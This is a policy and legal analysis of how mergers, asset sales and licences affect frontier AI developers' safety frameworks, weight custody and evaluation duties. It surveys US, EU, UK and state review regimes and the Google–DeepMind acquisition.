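# Using merger and acquisition review as a checkpoint for frontier AI safety obligations

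## What changes hands in an AI deal, and who reviews it

In a transaction review, a public authority examines a deal between companies and can clear it, attach conditions to it, block it, or ask a court to block it. Governments use these reviews to protect competition and national security. Deals involving companies that build AI models now go through them too, so governments might also use them to hold a buyer to the safety promises of the company it buys, although the reviews were not designed for this.

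Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to guard their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. If another company then buys the developer, the law sometimes transfers these promises to the buyer automatically. In other cases, they stay with the original company, which no longer has any models to test.

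Several AI companies agreed to sales or mergers in 2026. In September, World Labs, which builds models of physical space, announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD (World Labs, 2026). It expected closing, when ownership passes, by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approvals. The same month, two model developers, Cohere of Toronto and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, signed a merger agreement that also needs regulatory approval (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). In June, SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI, had agreed to buy the maker of the coding assistant Cursor for about $60 billion in stock, according to Law360's *SpaceX Inks $60B Cursor Deal As Gibson Dunn, Kirkland Lead*.

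### What can move, and in what form

A deal can transfer shares, weights, source code, staff, data, contracts for computing power, data centres, or some mixture of these, and the mixture matters for safety. Selling a data centre replaces one operator with another, but a seller of weights can hand over a copy and keep the original, which leaves two places from which the model could be stolen. A buyer who gets the weights without the staff who tested them misses much of what was known about the model's faults. Staff are a large part of the reason for the World Labs deal, in which co-founder Fei-Fei Li is to become AMD's chief scientist and will go on leading the team with two colleagues.

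The transfer can take four main forms. In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the company's shares from its shareholders. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts, debts and statutory duties. A statutory merger, in which one company absorbs another, has much the same effect. Under the Delaware provision reproduced in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), all the "debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to the surviving company, and others can enforce them as if that company had incurred them itself.

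A share purchase preserves only the obligations the developer already had. Much of its safety practice may be company policy, which the company can change. A new owner who appoints the board can have that policy rewritten the week after closing without breaching any of those obligations.

In an asset purchase, the buyer takes listed things out of the company and leaves the company itself behind. Liabilities that the buyer does not agree to take on normally stay with the seller, which is why lawyers in Freshfields' *Managing US risk* recommend this form to buyers who worry about inheriting trouble. Most US states recognise four exceptions, set out by West, in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*:

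- the buyer expressly or implicitly assumed the liability;
- the deal was a merger in all but name;
- the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller;
- the sale was a fraudulent attempt to escape liabilities.

West's own case involves the rubber boot company Hunter Boot USA. Two buyers took its inventory and trademarks but not the lease on its New York offices. The rent stopped within a few months, and the landlord sued the buyers. In 2025 a New York appeals court let the claim go forward on the mere-continuation theory. It considered whether the buyers had taken substantially all the assets, kept the name and some of the staff, and carried on the same business, and whether the seller had in effect ceased to exist. Under those factors, a company that bought an entire AI laboratory and ran it under its old name would seem open to a similar claim in New York, while one that bought only the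 weights probably would not.

Other states' laws favor buyers more. Texas has abolished the merger and mere-continuation exceptions by statute, and West finds Delaware's courts much stricter about continuation, since they look for the same legal entity and not just the same business. The Delaware Court of Chancery's general rule, as quoted in Ballard Spahr's *The Art of the Bad Deal* (2020), is that except in unusual circumstances, a successor "is liable only for liabilities it expressly assumes". Even when a liability passes to the buyer, someone must be entitled to enforce it. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals, drawing on a South Dakota case, held that a company ordinarily owes a contractual obligation only to the people it contracted with. Members of the public who read a developer's safety policy on its website have made no contract with the developer.

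A licence lets someone use an asset without owning it. The developer keeps its duties, and the licensee takes on only those in the licence, which may not include testing. But a licence that comes with a copy of the weights is close to a sale in practice. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* statement, which explains when ministers expect to examine a deal, gives an example of a licence the minister could review, in which a university licenses AI research to a logistics company with a foreign minority owner. A buyer can also obtain most of a company without buying it by combining a licence with hiring the developer's key staff.

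The last form is the minority stake, where an investor buys part of the company. The developer keeps its obligations, but who can influence its decisions may change. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) describes how the UK's Competition and Markets Authority assessed Microsoft's position in OpenAI. The authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, its exclusive supply of computing power and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. It still concluded that Microsoft lacked control in fact. Many merger rules apply only to a change of control, a deal after which a different person or group can decide how the company is run, so that conclusion put the partnership outside the authority's jurisdiction.

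### What a reviewer might carry forward

An AI deal can affect three kinds of obligation. Safety commitments are a developer's promises about its own future decisions. Most are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Weight custody covers who holds copies of the model's weights, where and how securely they are kept, and who may use or move them. An evaluation duty is an obligation to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to let others test it.

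Weight custody, evaluation duties and safety commitments would not be equally easy to preserve. A reviewer could set the terms of weight custody when the deal closes, and an inspector could check them afterwards. An evaluation duty recurs with every new model and takes money and staff time. Safety commitments depend on judgement, for instance about whether a test result is bad enough to delay a release, so a reluctant owner could leave the text of a safety framework unchanged while deciding each close case in favour of release.

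It can also be hard to establish what the obligations are. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US government was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before release, amid doubts about whether it was truly voluntary. By mid-October, the administration had still not published the scheme, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). An authority that wanted a buyer to honour the seller's evaluation duties would have to name them, which is difficult to do in a public order if the terms are secret.

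### Two families of review

*M&A in the AI Era* (Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues, 2025) singles out antitrust and national security as the two areas of law that matter most to AI acquisitions. Each has its own type of review. Authorities examine whether a deal harms competition in merger control, and whether it threatens national security or public order in investment screening.

Neither merger review nor national security screening is about AI safety as such, but screening comes closer. A merger authority typically worries that a buyer will gain control of something rivals need, such as chips or data, and cut them off. That worry does not arise if a model becomes more dangerous after a sale but its market stays just as competitive. A screening authority considers who will get hold of a technology and what could go wrong in their hands, so the theft of model weights is a fairly natural concern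 for it. The UK statement applies this reasoning to domestic buyers too, because a British company with poor information security can create a national security risk by buying a sensitive business. A safety framework that covers accidents as well as theft and misuse is harder to fit within screening.

The boundary between the families has been getting less clear. Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026) observes that governments increasingly use merger control to shape who owns strategically important technology. This gives authorities more reasons to look closely at an AI deal, though so far those reasons concern national advantage and resilience.

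| Regime | Trigger | Question for the reviewer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | Deal and companies above size thresholds | Does the deal harm competition? | Federal Trade Commission or Department of Justice; only a court can block |
| EU merger control | Companies' turnover, worldwide and in the EU, above thresholds | Does the deal significantly affect competition? | European Commission |
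| CFIUS (US) | Foreign investment that could bring control of a US business, or certain smaller stakes in sensitive ones | Does the deal create a national security risk that other laws do not adequately address? | Committee of nine departments and offices, chaired by the Treasury; the President can prohibit |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Purchase of a company active in a listed sensitive area, or a minister's decision to call a deal in | Does the deal create a risk to national security? | Government minister |

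The stages are similar in all four. The companies file and usually wait, officials investigate if they have concerns, and the deal is cleared, cleared with conditions, or prohibited. A condition is a binding promise, about assets or conduct, on which clearance depends. Merger lawyers call it a remedy, and investment-screening lawyers call it mitigation.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, both sides of a large deal notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait, usually for 30 days, while one of the two agencies examines it. If that agency wants more documents and data, it sends a "Second Request". The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and waited again, typically for another 30 days. At the end of its review, the agency lets the deal through, negotiates a consent agreement, or asks a federal court for an injunction.

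The European Commission's *Mergers procedures* give officials 25 working days for a first phase, in which they resolve more than 90% of cases, generally without remedies. A second, in-depth phase lasts 90 working days and can run longer. The Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court first.

Filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is largely voluntary, but it is mandatory for some deals involving critical technologies or foreign governments. Companies have a reason to file even when they don't have to, because clearance gives a deal a safe harbour, meaning the committee can reopen it only in limited circumstances. A full filing starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and then a 15-day period for the President to decide.

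The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions* lists 17 areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence, computing hardware and data infrastructure, in which a buyer may have to notify the government of a deal. Ministers clear most deals within 30 working days.

### The case for a checkpoint

The argument for attaching safety obligations during deal review is mostly about timing, because the companies need the government to clear the deal before they can close. Under section 13 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), a notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void, and a US or EU merger that needs a filing cannot lawfully close until the waiting period ends. A regulator who dislikes a developer's new safety policy when no deal is pending may have no comparable leverage.

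US merger investigators can also demand internal business documents and take sworn testimony, and companies before CFIUS normally have three business days to answer its follow-up questions. If the law allowed the inquiry, a reviewer could find out where the model weights are, who has access to them and which tests the developer has run, even if the company had not published this information.

During the review, the weights are still on the seller's systems and the evaluation team is still employed, so a condition written then keeps an existing arrangement in place. A year later, an official would have to rebuild that arrangement, perhaps after the team has left and the weights have spread through the buyer's network.

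Authorities already attach conditions to deals. CFIUS gives information security measures and board observer rights as examples of what it may negotiate. In merger control, according to Freshfields, the Department of Justice made Hewlett Packard Enterprise auction a licence to source code when it bought Juniper Networks, and the European Commission accepted a ten-year licensing commitment from Microsoft when it bought the games company Activision. Both merger conditions were meant to protect competition. Requiring a buyer to keep a safety framework or continue testing models would serve a different purpose, and whether an authority may do that depends on the legal test it applies.

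A developer may promise less in its voluntary policy if it expects a reviewer to make that policy a binding condition of sale. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, already urges companies to think carefully before making any voluntary commitments.

Deal review can reach only developers that take part in a reviewable deal. If a developer never sells itself, its board can weaken its framework without triggering a review by any merger or screening authority. A stock-market listing doesn't usually trigger one either, because it spreads shares among many investors without giving any of them control. SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

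Conversely, a deal can trigger a review even when it changes little for the AI developer. SpaceX and Tesla are reportedly close to a merger that may need approval in the EU and China, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026). In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official says the deal also faces real risks in the United States. Yet xAI would be on the buyer's side, and Elon Musk would still control it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts his share of the votes at 84% in SpaceX today and perhaps 74% in the combined company.

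## What happens to safety obligations when no one reviews the sale

Some safety duties are already law, so a buyer can inherit them even if no authority reviews the deal. A condition attached during a review is useful only if it adds to those duties. In California, New York and the EU, the duties fall mostly on whoever trained or developed the model. They survive a sale of the company's shares, but may lapse if the company sells only the weights. Voluntary commitments stay with the company that made them, but its owner can drop them.

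### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a parent with it.

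Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

These obligations continue after a share purchase, because the company that trained the model still exists. The purchase can also add duties. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue does not count as large on its own, but it can once a company with billions in revenue owns it. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* that affiliates could include major investors, in which case a big enough stake might have the same effect. Conversely, a conglomerate that sells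 its AI laboratory to a small owner may release the laboratory from the duty to have a framework.

The duty to have a safety framework is more likely to survive a sale than the standards the seller set in it. A framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testers and the security of unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum for most of them. The law also lets a new owner weaken the framework, as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

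If the company sells only the weights, the buyer may have no safety obligations under SB 53. The law has no clause on successors or transfers, and owning a frontier model doesn't make anyone a frontier developer. Retraining the model could, though the text is unclear about how much retraining is needed. A model's computing total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a lightly altered copy is still a frontier model. But the definition of a developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", which suggests that the buyer would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

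This matters less if the buyer is already a large frontier developer, since its own framework has to cover its frontier models, presumably including any it buys. The gap concerns buyers such as chipmakers, defence contractors and investment funds, which might want to run a model without ever having trained one.

The sale might count as a deployment. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and a buyer of the weights can do all three. On that reading, a developer that sold an unreleased model would have to publish a report at the time of the sale. The report would cover intended uses and, for a large developer, summarize its risk assessments. It would not have to name the buyer or say where the weights were going.

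SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A mitigation agreement with CFIUS could be such a contract, so a carelessly drafted condition in that agreement might override a state duty that would otherwise have survived the sale.

### New York's lost successor rule

New York legislators wrote a rule for this situation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as they passed it in June 2025, applied to a "large developer" that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, if a developer transfers "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and keeps none of those rights, the recipient "shall be considered the large developer" and takes on all the duties, however little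 it has spent on training.

The rule directly follows an exemption for universities doing academic research, and the law firm Baker McKenzie presented it as part of that exemption. Legislators may mainly have wanted to stop a company from obtaining an unregulated model from a university, but the wording is general and would have covered a sale between two companies. Its obvious weakness was that a seller who kept any of the rights would have remained the developer, and the buyer would have had no obligations under the rule, although some company would still have been responsible for the model after every sale.

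The successor rule was in the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, and Counsel Stack's copy of that version gives an effective date of 19 March 2026. On 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Hochul signed amendments she had negotiated with the legislature. They repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the successor rule and defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, in almost the same words as California's law. Most of the changes brought New York into line with California, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. That may be why the successor rule was dropped, since California had no such rule.

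The amendments also added section 1428 of the General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer must renew the statement every two years, "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", and whenever the information in it materially changes. A sale of the weights would therefore trigger a renewal. Most share purchases would too, because the statement has to identify the developer's main owners.

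The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact points. It does not have to cover the framework, the security of the weights or the buyer's plans for them. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who holds at least 5% or has done so in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only holders of 50% or more, so a private laboratory could have fewer owners to list after a listed company buys it.

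New York's new AI office does not have to approve the transfer, and section 1428 sets no waiting period. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Only large frontier developers have to file. A company that buys only a model's weights, and has never trained a large frontier model itself, could therefore argue that the section requires nothing of it, even though the penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates such a model without a required disclosure.

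Under the amended act, a large frontier developer may also argue in its defence that another person was responsible for a catastrophe or safety incident. After selling model weights, the developer could blame the buyer, and the buyer could argue that the act did not apply to it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. This evaluation duty is more direct than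 those in the two American states, where developers largely decide what their frameworks require.

In a share purchase, the provider stays the same. When only the model's weights are sold, it is less clear who the provider is. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market, such as software that screens job applicants, becomes its provider. The act has no matching rule for general-purpose models. A buyer that rebranded one could argue that it neither developed the model nor had it developed, and that the seller had already placed it on the market, since only the first supply in the EU counts as "placing". Regulators could reasonably reply that the duties are pointless unless they bind someone who holds the model, but the act's wording favors the buyer.

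The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address changes to existing models. A company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A buyer that heavily retrains the model would meet that test, but one that fine-tunes it for its own customers probably would not.

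### Commitments that belong to whoever signed them

Companies have also made promises to governments or the public, which carry less legal force than statutes. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks and define which risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The commitments have no clause on whether they bind a successor company. Cohere signed them but Aleph Alpha did not, so the text leaves open whether they would apply to all of the merged company.

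The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is somewhat stronger, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A new owner that withdrew the company from the code would still have to comply with the act by other means. But buying a model doesn't make the buyer a signatory. Meta, for example, refused to sign in 2025, so the code would no longer cover a model that Meta bought from a signatory.

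The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, though several bills are before Congress. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four parts: internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the audits. The companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

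The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Deutscher's summary doesn't mention what happens if a signatory is sold. Accounts also differ on which company Elon Musk signed for. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list xAI, while Reuters names its parent, SpaceX. If SpaceX sold xAI, that difference could decide whether the commitment went with xAI. A new owner could also replace the members of the board committee.

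The federal scheme for reviewing models before release is closer to following the model itself. It stems from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The scheme reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, although a source familiar with the briefing said neither of those terms was clearly defined (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, during which it stays in a secure environment with detailed access logs.

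A covered model might remain covered after a sale, because its capabilities don't change. But submitting it is the developer's choice, and a new owner could choose differently. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also appear to be outside the scheme. A buyer might therefore escape it by publishing the weights, which would be the worst outcome for weight custody.

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's AI centre evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A buyer's ability to take over or end such an agreement would depend on its assignment and termination terms, which GigaLaw does not describe. Without such terms, the agreement would stay with the company, and a buyer of only the weights would not be a party to it.

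Consumer protection law might bind a buyer to the seller's public promises. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, the FTC's consumer protection director, Jessica Rich, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep honouring its privacy promises after the deal, and that both could be breaking the law if it didn't. Privacy promises are an easier case than safety frameworks, because users had relied on them when handing over their data. A safety framework mostly protects people who aren't customers, and the company usually reserves the right to change it. WilmerHale still advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. A buyer that kept the seller's framework on its website while ignoring it would be making a misleading statement of its own.

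### One model, sold two ways

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in revenue has trained a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold and sells access to it in California, New York and the EU. It signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and has a testing agreement with the US government. The buyer is a large manufacturer that has never trained such a model and has signed none of these agreements. The sale takes place in 2027, when New York's law is in force.

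| Duty | Manufacturer buys the shares | Manufacturer buys only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and follow a safety framework (California, New York) | Continues, but the new owner can have it rewritten | Buyer probably has no duty |
| Report on new models before release (California, New York) | Continues | Buyer probably has no duty unless it does enough training itself |
| Report critical safety incidents (California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours) | Continues | Buyer probably has no duty; seller may never hear of the incident |
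| Protect safety staff who report dangers (California) | Continues | SB 53 probably doesn't cover the buyer's staff |
| Update the ownership statement (New York) | Company files | Seller files if it remains covered; buyer probably doesn't have to |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk (EU) | Continues | Unclear whether buyer is a provider |
| Seoul commitments and EU code | Company remains a signatory unless it withdraws | Buyer is not a signatory |
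| Government testing agreement | Continues, subject to its terms | Buyer is not a party |

If the seller keeps a copy of the weights, its duties continue for that copy, but the buyer may have no duties for its identical copy. A condition requiring the buyer to accept the duties of a frontier developer would therefore make a large difference in a sale of weights. In a share purchase, the legal duties continue anyway, so a condition would mainly help stop the new owner from lowering safety standards.

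### DeepMind's private terms

A seller can also negotiate safety terms directly with the buyer. The best-known attempt came when Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. No authority attached safety conditions to the deal, and the UK did not pass its investment screening law until 2021, so DeepMind's founders had to rely on whatever terms Google would accept.

Google has not published its agreement to acquire DeepMind, so its contents come from interviews and press reports. Co-founder Demis Hassabis told Steven Levy in *The Deep Mind of Demis Hassabis* (2015) that the agreement included an AI ethics board. Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google* that an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) that DeepMind created. Perrigo (2024) reported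 in *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* that the laboratory's leaders had also obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes.

Little is publicly known about the ethics board, and Google never announced its members. Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) reported that one idea was to use a legal form common to non-profit groups, reasoning that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. According to Olson, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead; if so, Google was left overseeing its own promise.

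In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. For several years, company policy overlapped with the promise DeepMind had reportedly won. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, which would have made it hard to tell which technology was still DeepMind's under a 2014 agreement. The following year, according to Perrigo, nearly 200 employees of the merged lab signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts.

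In February 2025, Google removed the list of ruled-out uses from its principles. In *Responsible AI*, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) explained the new approach by pointing to global competition over AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis, one of the sellers in 2014, was by then an executive at Google, the buyer.

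This doesn't prove that Google broke the 2014 agreement. The military term may have been narrower than the reports suggest, the parties may have changed it, or it may still apply in some form. Outsiders can't tell, and they couldn't enforce the agreement anyway. The sellers could presumably have sued, but the founders among them had gone to work for Google. OpenAI's later promises differ because it made them to public officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

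The founders were in an unusually strong bargaining position because the buyer badly wanted their laboratory, and it reportedly agreed to terms few sellers would think to ask for. Most of the people involved have since moved on. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman now works for Microsoft, and Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

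## United States merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

DeepMind's founders had only a contract to hold Google to its promises. Today, anyone buying a frontier developer in the United States will usually also have to clear review by the FTC or the Department of Justice under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. But the agencies can oppose a deal only to protect competition, so a safety condition would need some connection to a loss of competition.

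### From filing to lawsuit

In 2026, companies generally have to file if the buyer will end up with more than $133.9 million of the target's shares or assets. For deals up to roughly $535 million, one company usually also needs about $268 million in sales or assets and the other about $27 million. Any established frontier developer would exceed these figures. A sale of its model weights alone probably would too, since the Act covers assets as well as shares.

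Some deals are exempt at any price, such as those between companies that the same person already controls. Investors can also buy up to 10% of a company without filing if they do so "solely for the purpose of investment". According to A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster*, this exemption excludes buyers who intend to influence the company's basic business decisions. An investor who bought into an AI developer to strengthen or weaken its safety policy would presumably have to file.

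Most deals do not go beyond the first 30-day waiting period. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) cites a court finding that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or further requests. For the rest, staff may begin with an informal letter asking for documents. If they still have concerns, they issue a second request, a formal demand that extends the waiting period.

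Under the statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*, a second request can cover material "relevant to the proposed acquisition". Staff could therefore demand evaluation records or a list of who can access the model weights, if they had a competition theory that made those things relevant. They may now ask for less, because the Justice Department recently introduced a "targeted" second request. Lawyers at Paul Weiss, writing in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, see this as a commercially friendly step.

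An agency that still objects can negotiate changes or sue. On 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to stop the uniform supplier Cintas from buying its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion, two months after both companies certified compliance with their second requests (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). The FTC used to argue many of these cases partly before its own administrative judges, but it now brings them only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. An independent judge would therefore decide whether a safety concern counted against a merger.

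Companies take the filing seriously because penalties build up daily. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty for alleged filing violations, which a court has yet to consider. No comparable penalty applies to a buyer who files correctly, observes the waiting period and then disbands the seller's safety team.

### What the filing reveals

Companies currently file on the form that was in use before February 2025. The FTC replaced it that month with a longer one, but a federal court in Texas struck down the new form a year later, and an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal. Companies may still use the 2025 version.

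The older form, described in the FTC's *HSR Form Instructions* (2023), mostly covers revenues, shareholders and the industries in which both companies sell. It has no questions about safety commitments, evaluation duties or custody of model weights. The attachments could still contain safety information. Item 3(b) requires the deal agreement and other agreements between the parties, which would include terms like those DeepMind's founders reportedly won. Item 4(c) covers studies of the deal's competitive effects prepared for directors or officers. Item 4(d) covers the sales memorandum given to buyers and any analysis of expected savings, which might show a plan to cut the seller's testing staff. The filing could omit a safety framework that appears only on the developer's website.

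The 2025 form would have revealed a little more, because companies had to describe products in development that were not yet earning revenue. For a frontier developer, these products might have included an unreleased model.

The FTC could try to add a safety question when it next revises the form. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agency told the appeals court it aimed to publish any proposal by the end of 2026, and A&O Shearman's lawyers expect a final version in early to mid-2028. But the Act permits only questions "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break antitrust law, and the Texas court held that the benefits of a new question must also reasonably outweigh its costs. A safety question put to everyone who files would probably fail, since companies reported about 2,555 deals in the last fiscal year and few can have involved a frontier developer. The FTC could limit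 the question to AI developers, but it would still have to explain how the answers relate to competition.

The agencies are showing some interest in matters beyond competition. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) raises the possibility of asking companies whether they have met their obligations to CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, and what they sell to the military. Its only questions about AI concern the use of AI tools to prepare filings and answer second requests. In *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC 2026 0298 0001*, Hedger (2026), writing for the technology trade group NetChoice, opposes adding any AI items to the standard form and argues that specialised questions belong in second requests or voluntary letters. For now, an agency could ask about safety only in those requests or letters.

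### Who may see it

Antitrust lawyers and economists are not well placed to judge a model evaluation, so an agency might want help from a body such as the Commerce Department's AI centre. The agency probably could not share the filing with that body without the companies' consent. The Act exempts filings from freedom-of-information requests and forbids the agencies to make them public, except where relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, though Congress can still see them.

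The Act does not mention sharing filings within government. In 1985, two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not give filings even to state attorneys general, according to FindLaw's *What Role Should State Attorneys General Have in Clayton Act Premerger Enforcement?*. One of the courts conceded that the wording was ambiguous (*Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*, OpenJurist). Neither case was about sharing with other federal agencies, but the Justice Department has been careful about that too. Its *Sample Letter Waiving HSR Confidentiality For Other Regulatory Agencies*, from 2000, asks companies for a waiver that covers the Defense Department.

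Legislators have given other agencies access to merger filings by requiring companies to send copies themselves. Under a 2023 federal law, companies whose deal needs a defence review must give their filing to the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The department began requiring this in February 2026. Washington and Colorado require copies for their attorneys general, and California will do so from 2027. California's attorney general also enforces the safety framework requirements in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Whether the office can use merger filings for that purpose will depend on the confidentiality terms of the state's filing law. Congress could add a federal AI body to the list of recipients with a short amendment, but that body would receive only the information the form already covers.

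### The test, and why it limits conditions

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". An agency has to identify a market, roughly a group of products that customers treat as substitutes, and show that the deal would probably weaken competition in it. The companies can respond, for example, that new rivals would enter or that the agency has defined the market too narrowly.

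The same test limits what an agency can get in a settlement, because its bargaining power comes from its ability to sue. If it has no case under section 7, the buyer can refuse its terms and let the waiting period expire. If it wins in court, the judge must design the order to restore competition.

In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that a settlement entered as a consent decree may provide broader relief than a court could have ordered after a trial. The decree must still fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint rests. A buyer's promise to keep testing whether its models can help with biological weapons would not obviously further the aims of the Clayton Act, even if the buyer made it willingly.

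The Supreme Court has twice refused to weigh competition against other public benefits. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the city's second and third largest banks wanted to merge, arguing that a larger bank would bring business to Philadelphia and compete with New York for big loans. The Court replied that a merger that substantially lessens competition is illegal even if it might be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits." It said that Congress had already chosen to protect competition and that judges were not equipped to make that choice again.

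In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule in its code of ethics that barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the law did not allow it to consider "whether competition is good or bad". The case was brought under the Sherman Act and concerned an agreement between competitors, but courts apply the same reasoning to mergers.

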